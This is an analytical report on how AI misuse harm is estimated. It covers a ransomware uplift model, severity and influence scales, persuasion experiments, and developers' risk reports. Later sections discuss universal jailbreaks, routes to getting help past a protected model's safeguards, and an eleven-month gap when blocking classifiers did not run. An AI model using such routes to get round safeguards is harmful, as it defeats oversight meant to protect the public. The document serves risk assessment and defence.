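*10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × about $0.8 million = about $102 million*

This is about one five-thousandth of the losses from all cybercrime, for which Anterola and colleagues use a central figure of $500 billion a year.

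SaferAI checks the result against reported ransom payments. In its model, each gang collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If all affiliates earned at the same rate per person, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. But ransoms are only a fifth of the modelled loss, and this check does not test the rest, which is recovery costs.

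Parts of the baseline are inconsistent. The figures of 350 and 400 attempts both assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed. At the model's 6.4 percent, they would be about 550 and 625. Some of the records of past successes also show roughly three to six per "affiliate" a year, but SaferAI uses that word for a single person in this calculation and for a whole gang when it counts attackers. If an affiliate in these records is a gang, the model's figure of 13 successes per gang is too high, and the estimated annual loss falls to between $25 million and $50 million.

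### The same scenario with AI

The next table adds AI to the scenario. The estimates with AI come from simulated experts, described in the next section. "Saturated" means the model can solve practically all the tasks in both benchmarks. Ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
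| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success, from the likeliest value at each stage | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–1.5m) |
| Ransom per success, averaged over all victims | $0.17m | $0.21m | $0.19m |
| Annual loss, by simple multiplication | $102m | about $260m | about $590m |
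| Annual loss, by simulation | Graph only | $103m ($9m–1.75bn) | $196m ($30m–2.9bn) |

SaferAI publishes the stage values and the simulated losses. The simple products for the two AI columns are calculated from its figures, assuming that its ransom figures with AI are the amounts paid by victims who pay, not yet reduced to account for those who refuse.

The baseline of $102 million and the simulated $103 million cannot be compared to measure how much AI adds to losses, because they are calculated differently. The baseline is the product of the most likely value for each factor, while the simulated figure is the most common result of many random draws. When several uncertain factors are multiplied, a few very high results stretch the range upwards, and the most common result lies well below the product of the most likely values. Comparing the simple products with one another suggests that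 late-2025 AI raises the loss about 2.5 times and that saturation raises it nearly six times.

Most of the first increase comes from small gains at several stages. Each is at most about 11 percentage points, but together they raise the chance of success by about 70 percent.

The simulated losses for late-2025 AI range from $9 million to $1.75 billion, so the upper end is almost 200 times the lower. This range reflects uncertainty about losses in an average year, not how much losses vary between years. It therefore doesn't give an exceedance probability (the chance that losses exceed a given amount), although SaferAI acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer one. The upper end also isn't comparable with the $1 billion figure in the US state laws, which applies to a single incident.

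### Human experts and simulated experts

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the uplift for this scenario, and nine agreed. For each factor and level of benchmark difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters and answered again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. To save effort, SaferAI did not ask about stages where attackers already succeed at least 85 percent of the time.

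The number of attackers is hard to estimate because experts disagreed about what keeps newcomers out of the ransomware business. Some argued that the main barrier is social. One criminal group had required new affiliates to pay a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take threats from a well-known gang seriously. AI doesn't remove these obstacles. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would want to make many more attempts, since each one could attract the police.

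Repeating this process for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the specialists' time. SaferAI instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human specialist then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI could compare the simulated experts with human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6 percent of each other on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the model multiplies the quantities, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in the total were much larger, in places more than ten times those of the simulated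 experts.

The comparison is also slightly weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the two groups worked from different tasks. For late-2025 AI on Cybench, the simulated experts considered a model that could solve a task that had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes, while the human experts considered one that could solve an 11-minute task. The human experts estimated a larger increase even though they were imagining a less capable model on that benchmark.

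Neither the simulated nor the human experts were fully consistent. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task, although they were told that the AI could also do all the easier ones. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. SaferAI also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38.

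The simulated experts' probabilities closely matched those of the human experts, which is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one scenario and nine people, and nobody knows whether the human experts were right. The other eight models have no human estimates of uplift to compare with. If the simulated experts are as cautious about quantities in those models as they were in this scenario, the resulting estimates of the increase in losses are too low.

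### Which factors rose most?

SaferAI divides each increase among the four factors in proportion to the logarithm of how much each one grew. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the shares add up to 100 percent. When this method is applied to the simple products above, the chance of success accounts for about 59 percent of the increase with late-2025 AI, the number of gangs for 20 percent, the damage for 13 percent and the attempts per gang for 8 percent.

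No single factor contributes most in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would increase the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. The total number of attacks, which also depends on the number of attackers, grows most for invoice fraud and data theft. Among the stages of an attack, gaining entry, running the attacker's own software and doing the final damage tend to matter most, but the pattern varies a lot.

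SaferAI also looked for signs that AI would let attackers take on larger, better-defended targets. In the ransomware scenarios, it found more gangs attacking small companies but little change for large ones. In the models for power companies, more attackers turn to large targets as AI improves, but successful attacks increase less for large companies than for small ones.

In two scenarios AI seems to reduce the loss, which is doubtful. The simulated experts explained that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also recognised that a top state unit could stop using a tool that didn't help. SaferAI gives a second explanation, which is probably more important. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this lowers the average even when the best guess goes up.

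SaferAI's formula for the average of a quantity can lower an estimate even when a simulated expert expects AI to raise it. The formula adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides by six. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40, so the average is 13.5. If the expert thinks AI would raise the most likely number to 11, but gives limits of 8 and 14, the average falls to 11. The same effect may have reduced the estimates in the seven scenarios where the loss still rose.

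### Estimating the attacker's costs

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead looked for stages of an attack where AI reduces the resources needed. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez's team drew on more than 12,000 real cases involving AI in cyberattacks to choose representative types of attack. Experts then identified the "bottlenecks", the stages that each take up at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. The team then measured how much AI reduces the resources those stages require.

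In an invented example, an attack costs $10,000, including $4,000 for one stage. If AI halves the cost of that stage, the attack costs $8,000, and criminals can now profit from targets that bring in $9,000 on average. If AI instead halved the cost of a $400 stage, the attack would still cost $9,800 and few new targets would be worth attacking.

This approach makes it easier to see what to test, because a developer can measure how much time or money AI saves on a task. But to get from a 20 percent saving to an annual loss, an estimator still needs to know how many more attacks the saving would cause and how much each attack would cost its victim.

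Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the likelihood of each stage, an approach they think applies more easily to other kinds of risk. Their preference seems right for state sabotage, where profit isn't the aim. For criminal gangs, cost estimates could help with estimating the number of attackers and attempts, the factors on which SaferAI's experts disagreed most, because both depend partly on whether attacks are profitable.

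Some benchmarks also express success in dollars. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, known as bug bounties, to the people who reported them. Adding up the rewards for the flaws an AI model finds gives its score a monetary value. This total doesn't estimate harm, because a bounty is what a company pays to learn about a flaw, whereas the loss from an attack could be zero if the company fixes the flaw in time, or thousands of times the bounty if it doesn't. The total is better evidence of how much skilled work the model can replace, which belongs on the cost side of the calculation. SaferAI didn't even use the bounties to rank the tasks by difficulty, because larger bounties did not reliably correspond to harder tasks.

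### How good are the loss data?

Every source of loss data covers only some of the losses. Police figures include only what victims report. Insurance claims cover only insured companies and usually leave out the part of the loss that the policy doesn't pay. Independent analysts can try to include suppliers' and customers' losses after a very large incident, but there are few such incidents to learn from. SaferAI's ransomware baseline relies heavily on surveys and reports by security companies, which often conflict.

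Recent estimates of the average ransom payment range from about $550,000 to $2.7 million, partly because they cover companies of different sizes. SaferAI calculated its $550,000 figure by taking the typical payment of $106,000 that the security company Sophos had reported for companies with revenue between $10 million and $50 million, and multiplying it by the ratio of the mean to the median *demand* in earlier Sophos data. The share of victims who pay is about 30 percent according to two firms and at least 56 percent according to Sophos, which may have asked companies about their worst attack.

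Recovery costs matter more. SaferAI's recovery cost of $650,000 comes from a 2025 survey of companies with 100 to 250 employees. The previous year's survey gave $1.5 million for companies with revenue similar to those in the scenario. Using that figure would more than double the estimated annual loss, to about $213 million, nearly as large a change as the one from adding late-2025 AI.

Companies may hide attacks to protect their reputations, and they can't report attacks they haven't noticed. Attackers mostly publicise their successes, so there is little information about failed attempts. This under-reporting makes the number of attacks look too low. But if companies are more likely to report severe attacks, the average damage per attack looks too high. The two errors partly offset each other in the estimated annual loss, by an unknown amount.

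The number of attempted attacks also depends on how an attempt is defined. One source put ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million. SaferAI calculated that this total would require about 3,000 criminals to make some 160,000 attempts each in a year, and concluded that such totals probably include every scan or fraudulent email. SaferAI's own figure of 200 attempts per gang counts only attempts to break into a particular company, which come much later in an attack.

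Indirect losses are hard to define as well as to measure. The Sophos surveys cover downtime, staff time, equipment and lost opportunities at the attacked company, but not losses to customers whose orders don't arrive or suppliers who aren't paid. Including these losses makes the total more complete, but some of a company's lost sales may go to a competitor. An estimator therefore has to decide whether to count the victim's loss or the loss to the whole economy.

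Adding figures from different sources can also count the same money twice. If an insurer reimburses a ransom, for example, the payment may appear in both the victim's survey answer and the insurer's claims. SaferAI's scenarios could overlap in a similar way. Most of the harm from stealing and selling passwords comes when a buyer uses them in an attack. SaferAI includes an approximate figure for that harm in the seller's scenario, so adding a separate scenario for the buyers would count it again. SaferAI acknowledges that its nine scenarios are too narrow to add up to the world's total cyber risk.

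The baseline may also include some AI-assisted crime. For the baseline, SaferAI assumes that attackers' AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task used in the estimates. But GPT-4o could solve 12.5 percent of Cybench in May 2024, and some of the loss data come from 2024 and 2025. Any help criminals got from such models would raise the baseline and make the uplift look smaller.

### Would it be better to ask for the total?

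Critics have suggested that SaferAI should describe a new AI model and all its known abilities to cybersecurity experts, then ask them how much damage it would cause in a year. They argue that multiplying separate factors leaves out the most important effects. Many more people may attempt attacks if they become very profitable, and companies and governments will spend more on defence as losses grow. An expert estimating the total damage can account for both effects, whereas SaferAI's models keep defences fixed.

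SaferAI's researchers reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to answer and agreed on them more readily. They also cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. Experts who answer one broad question may be imagining different events, and a single total doesn't show which factor causes the risk or which defence would reduce it. The researchers accept that combining the factors could cancel the benefit of better answers, and they would like to try both approaches and check each against the other.

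The critics have the stronger argument about agreement. If experts agree on each narrow answer but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and SaferAI's model hides that disagreement by fixing the method of combination. But, as with the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, separate factors let a reviewer dispute specific assumptions, such as the success rate behind the number of attempts. Asking a few experts for the total as well would take little time compared with 50 estimates each, and a large difference between the two results would show that one of them left something out.

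There are few data on losses that clearly resulted from AI, so past losses can't yet be used to judge which approach is more accurate. Murray and colleagues point out that numerical predictions can at least be checked later.

### When AI models saturate the benchmarks

SaferAI's estimates depend on benchmark results from late 2025. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks its developer tested it on, and the best available BountyBench result for finding flaws was 12.5 percent. By 2026, the strongest models had saturated benchmarks such as Cybench.

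The method gives the same "saturated" estimate, about $196 million in the ransomware scenario, to a model that only just solves Cybench's hardest tasks and to one that is far more capable. For the more capable model, this estimate is at best a lower bound. SaferAI's criteria require a benchmark that current models have not saturated, so Cybench would no longer qualify.

The scores were a rough guide even before saturation. SaferAI ranks the tasks by difficulty and assumes that a model that can solve one task can solve all the easier ones. But the best model on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. SaferAI added up these ranks and treated the model as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. An attacker using that model would therefore have had three abilities that the estimate left out and lacked 12 of the 14 it included.

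The scenarios, baseline and simulation don't depend on particular benchmarks, so SaferAI could keep them and replace the indicators. Murray and colleagues mention red-team exercises, uplift studies and incident reports as other possible evidence. Trials on realistic company networks would probably provide better evidence about a whole attack than short puzzles do. But only the experts' answers link a score to a loss, so someone has to ask them again for each new indicator. By the time they answer, developers may have released a stronger model.

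Harder technical benchmarks would also fail to measure how well a model deceives people, which some scenarios depend on. Neither of SaferAI's benchmarks measures how well a model writes a convincing email or negotiates with a victim. SaferAI used Cybench for ransom negotiations, reasoning that its code-breaking tasks give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt a victim's data. Many of the human experts said they found it hard to draw any conclusion about negotiation from such tasks. Yet SaferAI estimates the largest increase from late-2025 AI for invoice fraud, which begins with a deceptive email.

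## How is damage to society estimated when it cannot be counted in deaths or dollars?

Unlike a ransomware attack, harms such as manipulation, political disruption, surveillance and loss of trust often have no specific victim, date or financial cost. Researchers therefore either grade these harms on a scale or measure a small part of them, for example how far one conversation changes someone's opinion.

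Every factor in the risk equation is hard to define or measure for this kind of harm. If a group uses a model to run thousands of fake accounts before an election, an attempt could be one message, one account or the whole campaign. To judge whether the campaign succeeded, an analyst has to know how people would have voted without it, which is hard to work out because politicians, broadcasters and friends were also influencing them. Even if the campaign decided the election, there is no agreed unit for measuring the harm.

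Some of these harms also build up without any incident to investigate. Trust in courts or newspapers can fall a little each year. If a government uses AI to read its citizens' messages, much of the harm may be that people stop saying certain things, which leaves no record.

Murray and colleagues intend SaferAI's method to cover harmful manipulation, but they do not claim that it works for more diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Loss of trust seems to be a risk of this kind. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and limited its scope to cyberattacks, weapons and parts of the risk of losing control of AI. They write that current methods can't handle the number of interacting variables needed to model the full range of AI risks.

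### Severity levels and likelihood bands

When exact figures would be guesses, an assessor can choose between broad bands instead. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a "semi-quantitative" method of this kind, based on one that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It has six levels of severity. The table shows part of the scale, and the full version also covers international conflict, the economy, jobs and the environment.

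| Severity | Deaths | Damage | Social disruption | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | Large protests that disrupt the economy | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | Riots and violence in several cities | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Widespread rioting, or martial law | The 9/11 attacks |
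| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $400 billion | Severe destabilisation of several states | The Iraq War, or Brexit |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | Breakdown of social order in dozens of countries | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Widespread collapse of civilisation | A third world war |

The boundaries between levels, measured in deaths, are rounded products of consecutive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55 and so on), so the gaps between levels widen as harm gets worse. Wisakanto and colleagues then converted deaths into other units. Up to level 5, one death corresponds to about $10 million (close to the $8.75 million that Righetti used) or to about 300 people out of work for a year. Their published table has $40 billion at level 4 and 15,000 unemployed at level 5. Both figures break the pattern and are almost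 certainly misprints, so the table above has $400 billion at level 4.

The scale has no formula for comparing riots or Brexit with deaths. Their placement is a judgement, and many people would dispute that Brexit was as bad as 40,000 deaths, or that it was a harm at all. Another example at level 2, the same level as a plane crash, is "systemic erosion, knowledge collapse, and over-dependency" on an AI system in a sizeable group of people. Assessors get no instructions for measuring this.

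Each likelihood band covers a tenfold range, from "one in ten or more likely" down to between one in 10 million and one in 100 million. A separate band covers practically impossible events. The assessor sets the period, such as one year or five, and can break a scenario into three probabilities: that the model has the ability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows.

Suppose a group uses a model to spread false claims about a vote count, and riots break out in several cities. An assessor puts the three probabilities for the coming year at 90, 20 and 3 percent (invented figures). Their product is 0.54 percent, which falls in the band from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Riots in several cities are severity level 2, so the matrix that combines the two scales gives a risk level of 4 out of 9. Martial law is severity level 3, and if the assessor thinks it is a tenth as likely as the riots,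 its risk level is also 4.

Each cell of the matrix covers a wide range. The cell for the riots spans 20 to 700 deaths or their equivalent and a tenfold range of likelihood, so the expected harm at its highest corner is 350 times that at its lowest. SaferAI's range for ransomware losses was also very wide, despite far better data. An assessor might not be able to justify choosing a single cell for the riots, because the 3 percent is little more than a guess. The method allows several combinations of severity and likelihood for one scenario. It also requires assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions, so a reviewer can at least see where the 3 percent came from.

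The summary of results is less suited to harm that accumulates, because it shows only the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. A hundred separate harms at level 2 still appear as a 2. Their combined effect is captured only if the assessor thinks to write another scenario in which they add up. Wisakanto and colleagues list this "accrual" among the mechanisms to consider.

Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but they include Wisakanto, who helped develop it. Murray and colleagues say that it produces a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, the tool was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, and they left later studies to check whether different assessors reach consistent results. Whether they do seems the most important thing to know about the method when the harm is riots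 or loss of trust.

### Grading influence operations by how far they spread

Investigators of covert influence campaigns have a simpler scale based on what they can observe. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) sorts campaigns into six categories by how far their messages spread beyond where the operators planted them.

| Category | How far the messages spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017, with 15,000 tweets in minutes and none a couple of hours later |
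| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | A pro-Chinese network on three platforms that got reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before news media covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | An Iranian false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
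| Five | Celebrities or politicians | A claim about Google and Hillary Clinton, promoted by a Russian outlet, that Donald Trump repeated in 2016 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

Nimmo chose to measure how far a campaign spreads because outsiders can't measure a change in opinion while the campaign is running. They seldom know what the operators want, and they usually discover the campaign late. He also distrusts audience figures. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen Russian posts on Facebook, but that number doesn't measure the posts' effect on anyone.

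Spread also differs from harm, as Nimmo acknowledges. In 2016, Russian operators organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people to bring firearms. This was a Category Six operation. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. The grade made sense as a warning, because an investigator who found the invitation before the rallies would have had good reason to treat it as urgent, but it would be far too high as a measure of damage.

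The opposite error may become more common with AI. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that try to go viral, but not for those that build relationships or blend into a community. A chatbot that changed a million people's minds in private conversations might never be rated above the lowest categories.

A developer could still use the scale in a safety case by estimating the chance that a campaign using its model reaches Category Five within a year. Investigators could later check this forecast against the campaigns they found. The developer would still lack an estimate of how much harm that spread would cause.

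### Measuring persuasion directly

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that assessing digital influence rigorously requires comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without it. Randomised experiments allow this comparison on a small scale.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) is the largest such comparison of AI with skilled humans. It consists of four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

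| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models lost their lead only when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, which cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

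The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group's, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect later faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, which nevertheless matters more for estimating harm than the size of AI's lead.

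### From a changed opinion to harm

Suppose a campaign gets 50,000 of a million voters to talk to a persuasive model. If each conversation has the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the average opinion across all voters moves by about 0.65 points immediately and by 0.1 points several months later. These points are on a scale of agreement, and nobody knows how many votes a shift of that size would change.

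The 50,000 is also a guess, and it affects the estimate more than the model's persuasiveness does. Replacing canvassers with AI roughly doubles the effect of a conversation, while the number of conversations could vary by a factor of thousands. Canvassers in the study received £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs about £33, and a million would cost about £33 million. AI could therefore add more to the risk by making such conversations cheap than by making them more convincing. But people outside a paid study may not want to spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger, and platforms may block the accounts.

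The estimate also depends on what the conversations replace. A voter who talks to a chatbot instead of reading a misleading leaflet might end up better informed. If both sides use equally good models, their effects may partly cancel out. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but the experiments did not test this. Hackenburg and colleagues list repetition and displacement among the questions for future research.

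Even a complete count of changed votes would not be an estimate of harm, because persuasion is a normal part of politics and can have good results, such as the money raised for children in the donation experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* defines manipulation by its method, which is to influence people by deliberately getting around or weakening their ability to reason. On this definition, a high persuasion score doesn't show that a model manipulates people. The paper also raises the question of whether harmless experiments can predict harm in the real world.

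Some developers do not make the distinction in their tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2026)* counts any significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation" and reports success rates of 82.6 percent for GPT-5.2 and 98.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An estimator can use such scores to rank models, but cannot get a value for *h* from them and gets only part of what is needed for *P*.

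### Do companies leave out what they can't count?

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped persuasion and kept three areas. When OpenAI announced the change, it said that to be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Loss of trust would probably fail at least two of these criteria, because it is hard to measure and develops slowly. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

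Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal at the time. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complained that the framework now applied only to specific, named and measurable dangers.

Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* generalizes this complaint. It compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and concludes that a risk tends to stay in a company's own framework if it is measurable, severe, easy to audit and easy to address without losing ground to competitors. Harmful manipulation is missing from most of the frameworks that companies designed for themselves, but they describe it fluently where the law requires them to. In May 2026, for example, it reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply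 with the EU Code. OpenAI states measurability as a criterion, but the role of competition is an interpretation based on which risks the companies list.

The reply is that a safety case must cover only risks that can be assessed. Neither a developer nor a reviewer can prove whether a model will reduce trust in institutions. A company required to give a figure would probably invent a reassuring one. Goemans and colleagues left numbers out of their cyber template for a similar reason. A framework meant to prevent mass deaths could also lose its focus if it had to cover every way AI might make society worse.

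This reply justifies leaving out an estimate of harm, but not the capability itself. Developers track biological capabilities without measuring how many people would die, and persuasion is arguably easier to test. The persuasion experiments had thousands of participants, far more than Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. A developer could set a capability threshold for persuasion, such as outperforming expert humans by a stated margin, and decide in advance which safeguards it would trigger.

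Severity is a better reason to treat persuasion differently. No experiment has connected persuasion to thousands of deaths, and the measured effects mostly faded within months. Slow harm also leaves time to respond, provided someone is measuring it.

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors who want to build a convincing safety case can end up choosing a convenient scope and excluding other risks by definition. A developer can reduce that danger by naming the harms it has left out and narrowing its main claim to match. For example, a reviewer can examine the claim that "the risk from biological and cyber misuse is acceptable", whereas "the model is safe" also covers manipulation and loss of trust, for which the developer has offered no evidence.

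## What do developers write about harm in their published reports?

Anthropic probably publishes more than any other large developer about the harm that misuse of its models could cause. Its Risk Reports discuss how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely it is, but sum up each risk in a few words, such as "low". OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of deaths and the damage in dollars, but sorts its models by ability. In 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI published much less about how they prevent misuse.

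### How Anthropic describes a biological attack

Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's models. The first, from February 2026, assesses four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research that makes technology advance dangerously fast. Only the two weapons risks clearly involve misuse.

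For known weapons, Anthropic starts with the size of the harm, which it illustrates with estimates of what Covid-19 cost:

- $8.5 trillion in lost output worldwide in 2020 and 2021, according to the United Nations
- $28 trillion in lost output worldwide from 2020 to 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund
- $10 trillion to $22 trillion in harm to the United States alone, including lost lives and damaged health

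These figures cover different places, periods and kinds of loss, so anyone estimating harm would have to choose one first. Anthropic uses them only to show that a pandemic costs trillions, so it doesn't choose one. It gives chemical weapons a lower priority because, it argues, a chemical catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, and the authorities could detect the early ones.

Anthropic then says that the share of the damage attributable to AI would depend on how much the model helped and what the attacker would have done otherwise, and that this share could be significant. Much of it could be worked out from an estimate of uplift. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 1.5 percent, then on average a third of the successes with the model would not have happened without it. For a pandemic that causes $14 trillion in damage, a third is almost $5 trillion.

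Anthropic notes that terrorists have rarely used such weapons and have caused few casualties with them. It cites Righetti's GovAI model as preliminary evidence that AI could materially raise the risk, but doesn't put its own values into the model. It concludes that a biological attack would be so damaging that the expected harm is "substantial", even if few people attempt one.

### From "substantial" harm to "very low" risk

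A few pages later, Anthropic rates its own models' contribution to this risk as "very low but not negligible". The two statements are compatible because the second accounts for the models' limits and the safeguards. The reasoning that links them is the part that resembles a safety case. It combines an inability argument for the weaker models with a safeguard argument for the stronger ones.

The inability argument relies partly on the trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants scored 1.7 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4 as with only the internet, and about 2.5 times as high with the stronger Claude Opus 4. The threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times, but Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 anyway because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That was cautious, but Anthropic doesn't say how many deaths a ratio of 2.8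 would correspond to or why it chose that threshold.

Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. It saves these expensive trials for models that might not need the stronger safeguards. This makes sense if the only decision is which safeguards to apply, but it leaves out the most important measurement for estimating harm, which is how much the most capable model would help someone who got past the safeguards.

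The safeguard argument focuses on "universal jailbreaks", methods of bypassing safeguards that work on almost any question in a subject. Anthropic had earlier predicted that a highly effective, publicly known one would be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. This prediction is the closest the case comes to giving a probability that the safeguards fail. In February, Anthropic reported that it knew of no such jailbreak in at least the previous six months. It also admitted that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks its paid testers found privately.

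If attackers can use the model only one day in ten, the size of the risk depends on how they behave. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make a fixed number of requests per day, in which case they would progress a tenth as fast. But an attacker who saves up questions and asks them all on the day the model is usable loses almost no time. Anthropic expects attackers to need dozens of queries, which a person could easily send in a day if they knew in advance what to ask. Anthropic would reply that people working through a months-long project don't know in advance, which is plausible for novices.

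Anthropic lists eight routes to sustained help from a protected model, including finding a private jailbreak, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's account and stealing the model's weights. It treats publicly known jailbreaks as the most likely route and describes most of the others with words such as "unlikely" or "plausible", which are hard to combine into an overall estimate. If each of eight independent routes had a 5 percent chance of being open to a determined attacker, at least one would be open about a third of the time. Readers can't do this calculation for the actual list because Anthropic gives no probabilities and redacted one route entirely.

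### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's list of exemptions from its blocking classifiers did not include the contractors who help train its models. In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, the company disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people converse with a model or compare its answers. The Next Web reported that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The exemptions Anthropic had described in February covered up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government users with security clearances.

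A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging, so the traffic was never reviewed. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with few resources. Anthropic thinks that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

The February report had anticipated the problem in general terms. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it would treat a failure of the classifiers as worse than a period when a jailbreak was available, and that it expected such failures to be rare. It also described regular tests that sent the same prompts to three platforms to check that each blocked the same content, but the human feedback platforms were not among them. Anthropic had given less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact because it had not found this useful enough. Such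 a review would probably have missed the contractors anyway, since nobody was logging their traffic.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on the platforms during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
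| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

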